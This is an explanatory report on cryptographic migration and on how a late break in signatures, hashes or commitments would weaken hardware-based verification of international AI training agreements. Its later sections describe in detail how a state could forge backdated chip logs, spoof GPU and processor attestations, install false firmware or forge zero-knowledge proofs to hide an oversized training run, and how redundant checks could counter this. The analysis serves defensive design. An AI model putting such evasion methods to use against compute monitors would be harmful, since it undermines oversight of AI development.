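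In December 2008, Alexander Sotirov, Stevens and others announced that they had forged a certificate authority. Using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, they prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest, one for an ordinary website and one for a new certificate authority. They bought the first from RapidSSL, a commercial authority that still used MD5, and copied its signature onto the second. They had to know in advance exactly what RapidSSL would put in the website's certificate, including the serial number, which they could predict because RapidSSL numbered its certificates in order. All major browsers trusted RapidSSL, so the forged authority could have issued a certificate for any website. The researchers gave the forged authority's certificate an expiry date in the past to prevent misuse.

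RapidSSL's owner stopped issuing MD5 certificates within hours of the announcement, but a Microsoft service that issued licences for remote-desktop software kept using MD5. In 2012, researchers discovered Flame, spying software that had infected computers in the Middle East. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to turn one of the service's certificates into one that could sign software, so Flame could be disguised as a Microsoft update. The certificate appears to date from February 2010, more than a year after the RapidSSL demonstration. Stevens found that the forgers had used an unpublished variant of the collision attack.

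A collision attack works only if a signer who still uses the weak hash function cooperates, usually unwittingly. If Microsoft had stopped signing with MD5 in 2008, nobody could have made Flame's certificate in 2010. An attack that recovers private keys is harder to stop because it still works after the signer has changed algorithms. Removing P-256 keys from browsers therefore matters even more than removing MD5 did.

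In February 2014, 18 years after Dobbertin's result, Microsoft distributed an update that made Windows reject MD5 certificates from public authorities. MD5 remained in use elsewhere, and in 2024 researchers exploited it to attack RADIUS, a protocol that many company networks use to check logins. They could produce the necessary collision in minutes and turn a refused login into an approved one.

### SHA-1 and Triple DES

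Finding a collision in SHA-1, another widely used hash function, should have taken about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack that needed about 2⁶⁹, around 2,000 times fewer. According to Barker and colleagues, in 2006 NIST urged US agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010.

The web took longer to stop using SHA-1. Google announced in September 2014 that Chrome would gradually stop accepting SHA-1 certificates, and public certificate authorities could issue them until the end of 2015. Chrome completed the change in January 2017. About four weeks later, Stevens and colleagues published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated the more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how both documents begin. NIST recommends that everyone stop using SHA-1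 by the end of 2030.

| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | 1996 | 2005 |
| First public collision in the full function | 2004, after 8 years | 2017, after 12 years |
| First public collision between documents with different chosen beginnings | 2007, after 11 years | 2020, after 15 years |
| Removal from public web certificates | 2014 on Windows, after 18 years | 2017 in Chrome, after 12 years |
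| Remaining use | RADIUS, attacked in 2024 | Other systems, with a target of 2030 for full removal |

Replacing a cipher has been no quicker. NIST introduced Triple DES in 1999 as a temporary measure until a stronger cipher was ready. It standardised that cipher, AES, in 2001, but did not disallow Triple DES until 2024, 23 years later.

Better algorithms were available for most of these years. SHA-1 already existed when Dobbertin published his warning about MD5, and NIST had standardised SHA-256 three years before the first serious attack on SHA-1. The delay came mainly from finding all the software that used the old functions and persuading its owners to change it.

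The web avoided a disaster with SHA-1 because attacks improved slowly. If the first collision had taken three years to find instead of 12, and websites had moved off SHA-1 no faster than they did, Chrome would have accepted certificates based on a broken hash function for about nine years. Barker and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that algorithms rarely fail without warning, but SIKE did, and AI-assisted research may make long warnings less common.

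### The deadlines now in force

Governments set most of the present deadlines with quantum computers in mind. Companies have added shorter ones since the findings of December 2026.

| Deadline | What has to change | What the deadline leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems have to use quantum-resistant algorithms | Equipment already in use |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting public certificate authorities' P-256 keys | Websites' own keys and private authorities |
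| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography | Systems that belong to others |
| End of 2030 | The most important other US federal systems use post-quantum key exchange | Signatures |
| End of 2031 | The same federal systems use post-quantum signatures | Less important systems |
| 2035 | The remaining federal systems finish migrating | Systems outside the federal government |

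The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, requires systems that the government has designated as high-value or high-impact to use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures a year later. It excludes national security systems, which have their own rules. A White House memorandum issued two days later adds other systems with highly sensitive data, but still gives the rest until 2035. Otto's report that the order moved the federal deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030 is therefore only partly right.

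The order also directs officials to propose a rule by 19 December 2026 that would require certain government contractors to meet NIST's standards, including those for post-quantum cryptography, by the end of 2030.

The 2027 purchasing rule comes from a policy called CNSSP 15, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. It applies the NSA's CNSA 2.0 list of algorithms to new acquisitions, while existing national security systems have until 2035. Stern (2026) explains in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* that national security systems include most of those run by the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, such as GPS and weapons. A radio bought in 2026 may therefore use the old algorithms for years after the rule takes effect.

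An official deadline also doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. US agencies had until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, which uses signatures to stop attackers from sending people to false internet addresses. The agencies had guidance and a pilot system to practise on, yet Hurst reports that NIST still finds federal domains without DNSSEC almost 17 years later.

Anthropic and OpenAI have set themselves a much more ambitious target than the government's. Both companies know what the new weaknesses are, so their haste is some evidence that 2030 and 2031 are too late for valuable systems. They have an advantage over most organisations because they control much of their own software and employ people who can change it.

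### Why Chrome can move so quickly

Google gave certificate authorities and websites 102 days' notice of the P-256 change, compared with more than two years for SHA-1. The notice was shorter partly because this step doesn't require a new algorithm. Browsers already accept certificates signed with P-384 or RSA, so a website only needs a new certificate from an authority that uses one of them.

The change also depends on relatively few organisations. Hurst found 340 authority certificates with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 owners in Chrome's programme. About 23 per cent of unexpired web certificates depend on those 340, or about 25 per cent by Chrome's count. One issuing authority at Google Trust Services, a sister organisation to Chrome, issued 65 per cent of the affected certificates. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority on the web, isn't affected because its elliptic-curve authorities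 already use P-384.

Most of the affected certificates will expire before Chrome changes its rule on 15 March, but their replacements may not. A 90-day certificate issued after 15 December would still be valid then, and visitors would see the warning unless the website replaced it early. Certificate authorities therefore have much less time to change than websites do.

The change is easier for an authority that already has another chain of certificates to issue from. Amazon has 35 elliptic-curve issuing certificates with keys larger than P-256, and DigiCert has 53. Google Trust Services has nine with P-256 keys and none with larger ones. Hurst, who founded it, explains that P-256 made websites slightly faster, and that P-384 seemed to offer no advantage because a quantum computer would break both. That reasoning left out the possibility of an attack that would affect the smaller curve first.

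Chrome will continue to accept P-256 keys in websites' own certificates for now, although Google encourages operators to replace them. Replacing certificate authorities' keys first is reasonable, because a stolen website key endangers only the sites named in its certificate. But a bank that changes its certificate authority and keeps its own P-256 key remains exposed.

Moving to post-quantum certificates will be harder, mainly because of their size. Google Chrome's *Moving Forward Together* says that one post-quantum signature can be over 20 times larger than the usual kind, and that connections often rely on more than five signatures. Five ML-DSA signatures take up about 12,100 bytes, compared with 320 for five P-256 signatures.

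Google's answer is the Merkle Tree Certificate. An authority arranges many certificates in a tree of hashes and signs only the top. A website can send a short list of hashes that connects its certificate to the top, and a browser that already has a trusted copy of the top doesn't need the authority's signature. For a million certificates, the list would contain about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Google is testing the system with Cloudflare, using an ordinary certificate as a backup for each connection, and plans the next phase for the first quarter of 2027.

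### What nobody can update

Some devices can't change their algorithms. Barker and colleagues point out that manufacturers can't alter the functions of an ordinary chip after it leaves the factory. When a computer starts, it may use a public key and a program stored permanently in its hardware to check the signatures on the rest of its software. If that signature scheme is broken, the only way to change it is to replace the chip.

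Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) are security chips that store keys and help to prove a computer's identity. According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. Switching from P-256 to RSA is possible, but signing is much slower, which is a problem if a server signs something for every connection. Moving the keys out of the chip would allow stronger algorithms but make the keys easier to steal. Garrett estimates that physically extracting a key from a TPM costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. A weak key inside the chip may still be safer than a strong one on a disk if breaking P-256 costs more than that, but nobody outside the group that knows the new findings can compare the two costs.

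A device that verifies signatures on its updates relies on the old signature algorithm when a new one is installed remotely. For example, if an industrial controller accepts only updates signed with P-256, the update that switches it to ML-DSA needs a P-256 signature. Once attackers can forge P-256 signatures, they can sign a false update that installs their own key, and the controller will accept it. The manufacturer has to make the change before the attack becomes practical, or send someone to each controller.

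Some chips have room for several public keys, so that the manufacturer can retire one if its private key is stolen. If all the keys use the same algorithm, the spares give no protection against a late break of that algorithm. Storing keys for two unrelated signature schemes and requiring both signatures creates a hybrid, which protects the chip if either scheme is broken, without any later change.

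For hardware that has to last for decades, Barker and colleagues recommend the most conservative version of each algorithm. Signature schemes based only on hash functions are a natural choice because their security doesn't depend on lattices or elliptic curves. NIST standardised one such scheme, SLH-DSA, in 2024. At its smallest size, it has a 32-byte public key and a 7,856-byte signature. A signature that long would burden a web connection but adds almost nothing to an update of several megabytes.

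Owners of existing equipment have fewer options. They can put a gateway in front of an old machine to encrypt its traffic with a current algorithm. The gateway protects data only between itself and the other end of the connection, and it can't fix the check the machine performs at startup. The White House memorandum tells agencies to identify systems that can't support post-quantum or hybrid cryptography and prioritize replacing or retiring them.

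Hurst suggests that buyers ask a supplier to show them how to change the algorithm that checks a device's software. If the change requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

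## What does an AI verification regime lose if one cryptographic part breaks?

Hardware that can't change its algorithms is a particular problem for proposed international agreements on AI, because rival states would rely on records from each other's chips. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have worked out in some detail how to check compliance with one.

### How inspectors would check a training run

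The basic design comes from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Permitted and forbidden training runs need the same hardware, so inspectors have to find out what the chips computed:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses the work and hashes the model weights in the chip's memory. The chip either stores the digest in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
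2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its settings, its data in order and intermediate copies of the model. The inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read their logs and ask for the transcript behind each digest. The developer supplies it inside a sealed computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster repeats short stretches of the training to see whether they lead to the recorded weights.

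If the snapshots came on a fixed schedule, the developer could load harmless weights just before each one. The retraining check had no security proof in 2023, and researchers had already fooled an earlier version of it.

Shavit estimated that with ten million AI chips in the world, about 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of around 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. That would take roughly 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

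He did not expect the chips' own security to withstand a state that can take them apart, so he relied on inspectors to notice the physical damage that such attacks usually leave. A late break would get around this safeguard, because a forger who can compute a private key from the public one does not need to touch the chip.

### What newer proposals add

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. This processor could block forbidden work as well as record it. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), lists limits on total training compute among the possible uses.

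Another approach puts the monitoring outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes network taps that hash all data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors receive the hashes immediately and can later demand the data behind any of them. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor.

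In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four include cryptographic proofs of training, and three include chips that need a signed licence to keep working. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors also review logged training data for signs of banned research.

Shavit considers the theft of a chip's key, as do Petrie and Aarne. A late break is worse because it endangers every key that uses the broken algorithm. Its consequences for these designs mostly have to be inferred from how each part works.

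### Which algorithms the hardware uses

NVIDIA's H100 is a graphics processor (GPU), the usual type of AI chip. It leaves the factory with a secret key fused into the silicon. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), the chip combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive another key, which signs its attestation reports. Five certificates link that key to NVIDIA's root. The GPU works with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, which needs its own attestation.

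*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) leaves the names of NVIDIA's cryptographic algorithms out of scope. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (NVIDIA, 2025) lists the curve P-384 and the hash function SHA-384 for several network adapters and the NVLink 6 switch, which connects GPUs. OpenPRoT, an open specification for security chips, also requires P-384 and makes smaller curves optional. *EnclaveX* (2026), a research prototype for confidential AI, relies on an attestation service that uses Ed25519.

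| Part | Example | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| GPU attestation | NVIDIA H100 | Elliptic curve, very probably P-384 |
| Network device attestation | NVIDIA adapters and switches | P-384 with SHA-384 |
| Processor attestation | Intel TDX | P-256 |
| Processor attestation | AMD SEV-SNP | P-384 |
| Attestation service | *EnclaveX* | Ed25519 |
| Compact zero-knowledge proofs | Many proof systems | Pairing-based curves, often BN254 or BLS12-381 |

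All of these would fail against a large quantum computer, and those that use P-256 or Ed25519 could fail sooner if the suspicions about 256-bit curves are correct.

### When the signatures on the chip logs fail

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations. In 2028 a state reports a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations on 2,000 chips over 35 days. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, as Shavit assumed, the run leaves about 7,000 signed log entries. In 2030, someone finds a way to compute the chips' private keys from their public keys.

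Suppose the report was false, and the run lasted 70 days and used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Deleting the second half of the logs would have left a suspicious gap, but after the break the state can fill it with new entries, dated 2028, that show the chips running an approved model. The state doesn't have to fake any training, because the first 35 days are genuine and end below the limit. Retraining would confirm that the transcript leads to the recorded weights, but only the signatures showed which chip recorded those weights and when.

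A rival could use the same break to accuse a state that had told the truth. The rival would make up a digest, sign it with the key of one of the state's chips, date it to day 50 and demand the matching transcript. The state couldn't comply because no such transcript exists, and in Shavit's design a refusal is an indication of guilt. Calling the entry a forgery wouldn't clear the state, because a guilty state would say the same about a real entry.

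Which side gains depends on who has held the logs since 2028.

| Who has held the full logs | Can the state hide a violation? | Can the rival invent one? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the state | Yes, by replacing entries | Yes, by claiming to have found an entry the state left out |
| Only the rival | No, but it can say that real entries are forged | Yes, by adding entries |
| Each side has its own copy | Not from the rival, but other countries can't tell whose copy is genuine | It can't convince the state, but it may convince other countries |

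If the signature scheme breaks, a rival with separate copies of the logs can still decide for itself whether the state cheated, but it can't prove its case to the other members of the agreement, who may have to approve sanctions. The break also affects every old log whose date depends on the signature alone.

### One key or thousands

The number of keys matters if each one takes a long time to break. At two weeks per key, one machine would need about 77 years to break the keys of 2,000 chips, unless work on one key helped with the others. A forger could instead break a single key in the manufacturer's certificate chain and use it to certify 2,000 invented chip keys. Inspectors would notice the difference if they had saved the chips' real public keys in 2028, but not if they had saved only the manufacturer's root certificate.

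*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that produces a signed record of each training job, so that others can check which data and settings went into a model. The prototype signs all of these records with a single key pair, so anyone who broke that key could forge the training records of every model on the platform.

Manufacturers may be able to forge records even while the algorithm is sound, and a late break would let everyone else do the same. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, found that Intel could alter an attestation and re-sign it, leaving the certificate chain intact. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a rival of the United States might still worry about it, since Intel and NVIDIA are both American.

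### Live checks on a chip

In a live attestation, the inspector sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with hashes of its firmware and settings. If the signature algorithm broke in 2030, earlier checks would remain valid, but the state could then have ordinary computers answer in place of monitored chips and use the real chips for a hidden training run. If the algorithm is fixed in the hardware, the state could keep doing this for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with new built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

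Checking an H100 normally involves two attestations, one from the GPU and one from the processor that controls it. Each signature covers a different component, so the pair is not a hybrid, and breaking either one may be enough to defeat the check. CENSUS points out that the GPU's report doesn't show whether the driver software that controls the GPU is genuine, which only the processor's attestation can establish.

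Researchers have already exploited this dependence by tapping a server's memory bus to extract Intel attestation keys. They then ran GPU workloads outside the protected environment and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. If P-256 failed, a forger could do the same without opening the server, even if NVIDIA's own signatures were still secure.

### Firmware, updates and licences

Chip logs are useful only if the firmware writes them correctly. In Shavit's design, chipmakers sign only firmware that takes the required snapshots, and the chips will not run any other firmware. If that signature scheme fails, the state can install firmware that stops logging after day 35.

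Gu and colleagues describe a further safeguard in the H100. False firmware would change the measurements in the chip's attestation report, and a verifier compares those measurements with a list of approved values. But the list is also a signed file, so if the same break affected the firmware, the reports and the list, a forger could change all three to agree.

False firmware can also erase or rewrite the 2028 digests if they are stored only in the chip's protected memory. The state gains most from this, because it controls its own chips. A rival would first have to get an update into the state's data centre, but could then use the update to sabotage the chips.

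Enough of the parties chosen in advance would need to approve updates to a guarantee processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes similar plans for training runs, in which chips start work only when every required party has signed. Requiring five governments' signatures protects against one dishonest government or one stolen key, but not against a break in an algorithm that all five use.

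Under Petrie and Aarne's proposal, an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. A state that forged one update could therefore make itself the only approver, and the other governments would remain locked out even after they moved to a sound algorithm.

### Commitments to training records

The hashes in these designs are much less exposed than the signatures. To replace the 2028 transcript in 2030, the state would need another transcript that has the same digest and also passes the retraining check. Nobody has a practical way to find a second input with the same digest, even for MD5.

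Before training, a state that already had a secret collision attack in 2028 could prepare two lists of training data with the same digest, one harmless and one forbidden, and later show inspectors the harmless list. Doing the same with the chips' weight snapshots would be much harder, because the state can't predict when the firmware will take them.

The network taps also depend on hashes, but a failed signature scheme would hardly affect their archive, because the inspectors have held the digests from the start. The taps also use coin-flip protocols to fill the spare fields in internet packets with numbers that neither side controls. These protocols usually begin with a commitment, and an operator who could change it after seeing the other side's choice could steer the numbers and use them to smuggle out the results of a hidden run. This attack would work only while the taps were running,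 and only the operator would gain from it.

Commitments based on elliptic curves are more vulnerable. Suppose that in 2028 the state published a Pedersen commitment to its total compute, which it has to open in 2030. If the curve is broken before then, the state could have used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and open the commitment as 6 × 10²⁴. The rival still can't learn the true figure from the commitment, because Pedersen commitments hide their contents unconditionally.

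### Zero-knowledge proofs of compliance

A state could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its total compute is below the limit. In 2023, Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient for the largest training runs. They seem better suited to smaller claims, for example that the compute recorded in committed logs adds up to less than 10²⁵ operations.

Many compact proofs use pairing-based curves, which let a verifier check relations between numbers without seeing them. A proof in Groth16, a widely used system, takes 128 bytes on the curve BN254. Before anyone can use the system, its operators generate secret random numbers, publish curve points computed from them and destroy the secret numbers. Someone who can break the curve can recover those numbers from the published points. They can then forge a proof of any false statement in that system, and nobody can tell it from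 a genuine one.

In the running example, a break in 2030 would let the state forge a proof that an oversized run had stayed below the limit. Inspectors could then rely on a proof only if they had checked it before the break or had separate evidence that it was made before then. If the setup was honest, old Groth16 proofs would still hide the state's secrets, even from someone with unlimited computing power, so the rival would gain little from the break.

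### Model secrets and inspection data

A failure in key exchange has the opposite effect. Suppose the state sent its training transcript to the sealed cluster in 2028 over a connection protected by X25519 alone, and the rival recorded the traffic. If X25519 later fails, the rival can read the training data, the settings and the model's weights. This harms a state that complied more than it harms one that sent false records.

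The link between a processor and a GPU has a similar weakness. Confidential computing encrypts the data that crosses this link. Gu and colleagues found that all 44 encryption and authentication keys on an H100 come from one master secret, which the two sides agree on at the start of a session. CENSUS adds that NVIDIA's driver doesn't mix in a key shared beforehand. Someone who recorded the whole session and later broke its key exchange could therefore derive every key and read the weights sent to the GPU.

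A signature failure alone can also expose secrets if a system releases keys based on an attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain passes verification. If the rival controlled the hardware in the sealed cluster, it could forge an attestation that the cluster was running the agreed software. The state would then send its model to a machine that could copy it.

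Stored models can be at risk for longer. CENSUS describes an arrangement in which a separate server, called a key broker, holds the key to an encrypted disk and releases it to any machine with a valid attestation. Suppose the rival copied the state's encrypted disk in 2028 but couldn't read it. In 2030, the rival could forge an attestation, obtain the key from the broker and decrypt the copy, even though the disk encryption was still sound. It could do this until the broker stopped accepting the broken signature scheme or deleted the key.

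## Could redundant checks keep an AI agreement verifiable after a break?

In the running example, a state did a 70-day training run in 2028 and hid the second half by forging log entries after its chips' signature scheme was broken in 2030. Negotiators could guard against this by using two cryptographic schemes in the logs instead of one and by adding checks that don't depend on the chips.

### Doubling the cryptography in the chip logs

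Suppose each chip signs every log entry with both P-384 and ML-DSA, and inspectors accept an entry only if both signatures are valid. If someone breaks elliptic-curve cryptography in 2030, neither the state nor a rival trying to frame it can forge entries dated 2028. ML-DSA adds only about 17 megabytes to the run's 7,000 entries, and SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme with larger signatures, would add only 55.

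The keys are a bigger problem because each chip needs both private keys from the day it leaves the factory, and the manufacturer has to sign the chip's certificates with both schemes. A fault in either signature also makes a genuine entry invalid. If one signature in 10,000 were faulty, the run would have about 0.7 invalid entries with one scheme and 1.4 with two. An agreement should therefore treat an entry with only one valid signature as unresolved, not as proof of cheating.

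A less demanding safeguard prevents backdating no matter which signature scheme fails. The run produces about 200 entries a day. The state could hash each day's entries together and give the 32-byte digest to several other countries. An entry forged in 2030 and backdated to 2028 would not match the digest those countries already held. The state could still leave out an inconvenient entry before computing the digest, so each chip would also have to number its entries to make gaps visible.

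For the training records, the state could give inspectors two digests of each file, for example from SHA-256 and SHA3-256. If the state used a secret SHA-256 collision to pass off a forbidden list of training data as a harmless one, the two lists would still have different SHA3-256 digests. Adding the second digest gives up some secrecy, because a weakness in either function might help a rival confirm guesses about the data.

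Zero-knowledge proofs are the part that takes the most computation to double, so two proofs make sense only for small claims, such as a claim that the logged compute totals less than 10²⁵ operations. The state could prove this once with Groth16 and again with a system that relies only on hash functions. To pass off a false total, it would have to forge both proofs. But the added proof may not hide the state's secrets as well as Groth16 does. Both proofs also start from the same logs, so neither would reveal that a chip had recorded the wrong thing.

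### Why secrecy is harder to protect

Each new check makes cheating harder, because a false claim has to pass all of them. But most checks need access to the state's data, so adding them also raises the risk of a leak, and a single leak is enough to expose the data. If each inspection system has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking a model's weights, the chance of at least one leak is 9.75 per cent with two systems and about 26 per cent with six.

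A hybrid key exchange protects inspection data on its way to the inspectors, but it can't protect it from a machine that has to decrypt it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a physical barrier for this case. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers in a sealed cluster, while the inspected state would control everything that left the building and might let out only a "pass" or "fail". If a late break let a rival forge an attestation and load software that copied the model, the rival would still have to get the copy out of the building.

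### How nuclear inspectors pair their checks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already pairs checks in this way. Its inspectors can't watch a nuclear store all year, so they use seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved the material since they last measured it. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes a backup, which is a second device of a similar kind, from "dual" containment and surveillance. In a dual system, two devices cover each plausible route for removing material, and the same kind of tampering or failure must not be able to defeat both. Two different types of seal qualify, as does a seal paired with a camera.

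Both devices have to give a good result. If either doesn't, inspectors have lost their unbroken record of the material and need to verify it again (Haddal, Finch and colleagues, 2018, *Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge on Nuclear Waste Destined for Geological Repositories*). The cause may be innocent, such as a lighting failure. The IAEA's 2022 glossary says that an anomaly doesn't necessarily mean anyone has removed material, and that inspectors ultimately settle the question by verifying the material itself.

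The IAEA normally reserves dual systems for material that is hard to measure again. Haddal and colleagues studied plutonium waste bound for an underground repository in New Mexico and thought a single measure would probably be enough for the journey, because inspectors could check the drums on arrival. Once the drums are underground, nobody can check them again, so the IAEA's policy calls for dual measures there. At two power reactors in Argentina, a battery-powered neutron detector has served as half of a dual system during spent fuel transfers.

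Like the buried waste, and unlike the drums in transit, a finished training run can't be fully rechecked. Inspectors can retrain part of the model to test the transcript, but they can't go back to 2028 to see what else the chips were doing, so they need a second, independent record from the start.

The IAEA's seals also suggest that an AI agreement could prepare for a late break by pairing cryptographic checks with checks that don't use cryptography. The agency's active seals are electronic and use cryptography to protect their identity and data. Its passive seals have no electronics, and inspectors recognise them by a number and unique markings on the body. Someone who broke the cryptography might imitate an active seal, but a passive seal on the same container would be unaffected. A second active seal, even from a different manufacturer, could fail along with the first if both used the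 same signature algorithm.

### Blockchains that require two proofs

Some blockchain developers require two kinds of proof before they release money. Taiko and Base are "rollups", which process transactions on their own computers and post the results to the Ethereum blockchain. Software on Ethereum checks a proof of each result before customers can withdraw funds that depend on it.

Taiko accepts four kinds of proof. Two are zero-knowledge proofs, from systems called SP1 and RISC0. The other two use SGX, a protected area inside Intel processors, to re-run the transactions and sign the result. One of these uses Geth and the other uses Reth, which are independently written programs. Under an earlier rule described by L2BEAT, a site that tracks rollups, the two SGX proofs were enough on their own. A flaw in SGX could have defeated both. L2BEAT's *Taiko Alethia* records that since 3 August 2026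 at least one of the two required proofs has had to be a zero-knowledge proof.

Taiko said it used several proofs because a bug in one system is unlikely to recur in exactly the same form in another. But OpenZeppelin's *Taiko Shasta Protocol Audit*, conducted in late 2025, reported the same critical flaw in the code that checked SP1 proofs and the code that checked RISC0 proofs. Each confirmed that a proof was valid without confirming which program the proof was about, so an attacker could have run a malicious program and had its result accepted. Taiko fixed the flaw. SP1 and RISC0 were separate systems, but the same project had written the code that connected them to Ethereum.

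The proofs are even less independent against a late break. Both zero-knowledge systems wrap their final proof in Groth16 on the curve BN254 to make it easier to check, and an SGX proof is an elliptic-curve signature. A practical attack on all curves of about 256 bits could therefore let someone forge every permitted pair of proofs. Taiko chose its proofs mainly to protect against bugs. The designers of an AI agreement would also have to compare the mathematics that each proof relies on.

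Base launched a similar system on 28 May 2026, according to its upgrade notes. Usually, a protected server at Amazon re-runs the transactions and signs the result. One proof is enough after a long wait, and a matching zero-knowledge proof shortens the wait to a day. Anyone can use a zero-knowledge proof to overturn a false result from the server.

| System | What counts as a pass | What happens if the checks disagree |
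|---|---|---|
| IAEA dual measures | Both devices give a good result | Inspectors verify the material again |
| Taiko | Two proofs agree, at least one of them zero-knowledge | The transactions don't go through |
| Base | One proof and a long wait, or two proofs and a short one | A zero-knowledge proof overrides the protected server |

Taiko's *Pacaya Fork* describes how this rule replaced an older one that let people contest a proof after it was submitted. Stopping at every disagreement is safe only if honest participants rarely disagree. The version that OpenZeppelin audited was meant to block progress whenever two records of the same step differed, until Taiko's governing body installed an upgrade. But two honest records could differ because one arrived after a deadline that changed the deposits at stake. An attacker could also cause a conflict on purpose, and the resulting backlog could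 have locked the system permanently. Taiko's developers decided to remove the blocking rule.

An AI agreement that halted chips after every disagreement between checks would have the same weakness, because anyone who could corrupt one log entry could shut down a rival's data centre. Base's approach would require rival states to agree in advance on which check to trust most, and a late break might compromise that check. The IAEA's approach suits an agreement between rivals better, because a disagreement only obliges inspectors to gather more evidence. They can do so only if another kind of evidence is available.

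### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of evidence, or layers. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that could in principle verify a whole agreement without the others. To do that, it has to establish four things:

- the state really did the work it declared
- that work followed the rules
- known data centres did no undeclared work
- the state has no hidden data centres

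The table gives their assessment of each layer in mid-2025.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Relies on the AI chips' own security? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Records that the chips sign | Yes | Common in some form, but probably too weak against a state |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips | No, but the taps must be secure | The most thorough kind needs redesigned hardware |
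| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical readings, plus re-running samples of the work | No, but the sensors and the inspectors' computers must be secure | Could be added to existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | No | Usable fairly soon |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | No | Usable fairly soon |
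| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | No | Already in use for other agreements |

A late break in signatures would do the most damage to the chips' own records. In the running example, network taps could still expose the long run, because inspectors would have held digests of its traffic since 2028. A power meter would help less, because it would show that the chips were busy for 70 days, but the forged entries would list the second half as approved work. Inspectors would need power readings detailed enough to tell one kind of work from another.

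The people who ran the training would also know it lasted 70 days. The paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and the one on Google's Gemini models listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues note that staff can also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers. Breaking an algorithm may take only a few specialists, but forging logs for 2,000 chips and preparing a matching cover story would probably involve more people. A state could still restrict the secret to a small, closely watched group, which will get easier as AI does more of the work.

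The layers also differ in precision. Chip records can show exactly which code and data a chip used, while outside devices give only indirect evidence of this. If the chip layer failed, the others might reliably detect a run at ten times the limit but not one 20 per cent over it. Negotiators could allow for this by setting the legal limit below the level they consider dangerous.

Several layers of monitoring at one data centre don't help inspectors find another that they don't know exists. Baker and colleagues note that a state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, so the system is only as strong as the weakest of its four parts. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false reports about known chips but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the state would build a hidden data centre. Adding a second signature to the chip logs wouldn't make inspectors more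 likely to find it.

### What later work adds

Cankaya and colleagues do not address that gap in the main 2026 follow-up on network taps, because they exclude undeclared chips from its scope.

Other researchers are more sceptical that the tools are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that international proposals depend on tools that don't yet exist at the quality a government would need, including compute meters on chips and cryptographic proofs that training followed the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten assess whether verification methods are technically feasible, but not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. These problems could matter as much as the technology, since a state may reject a sound device because it doesn't want foreign equipment in its data centres.

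*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying such tools on export controls first. Some of these checks, such as independent audits of whether exporters have investigated their customers, are already fairly well established. A trial would let inspectors measure how often each check fails. But it would be an easier test than an agreement between rivals, because the exporting government has power over the companies that sell the chips.

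### Missed violations and false alarms

More checks catch more violations but also raise more false alarms. Suppose each check misses 20 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest training runs, and the checks fail independently. These numbers are illustrative, though the IAEA's 2022 glossary also gives 1 per cent as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate.

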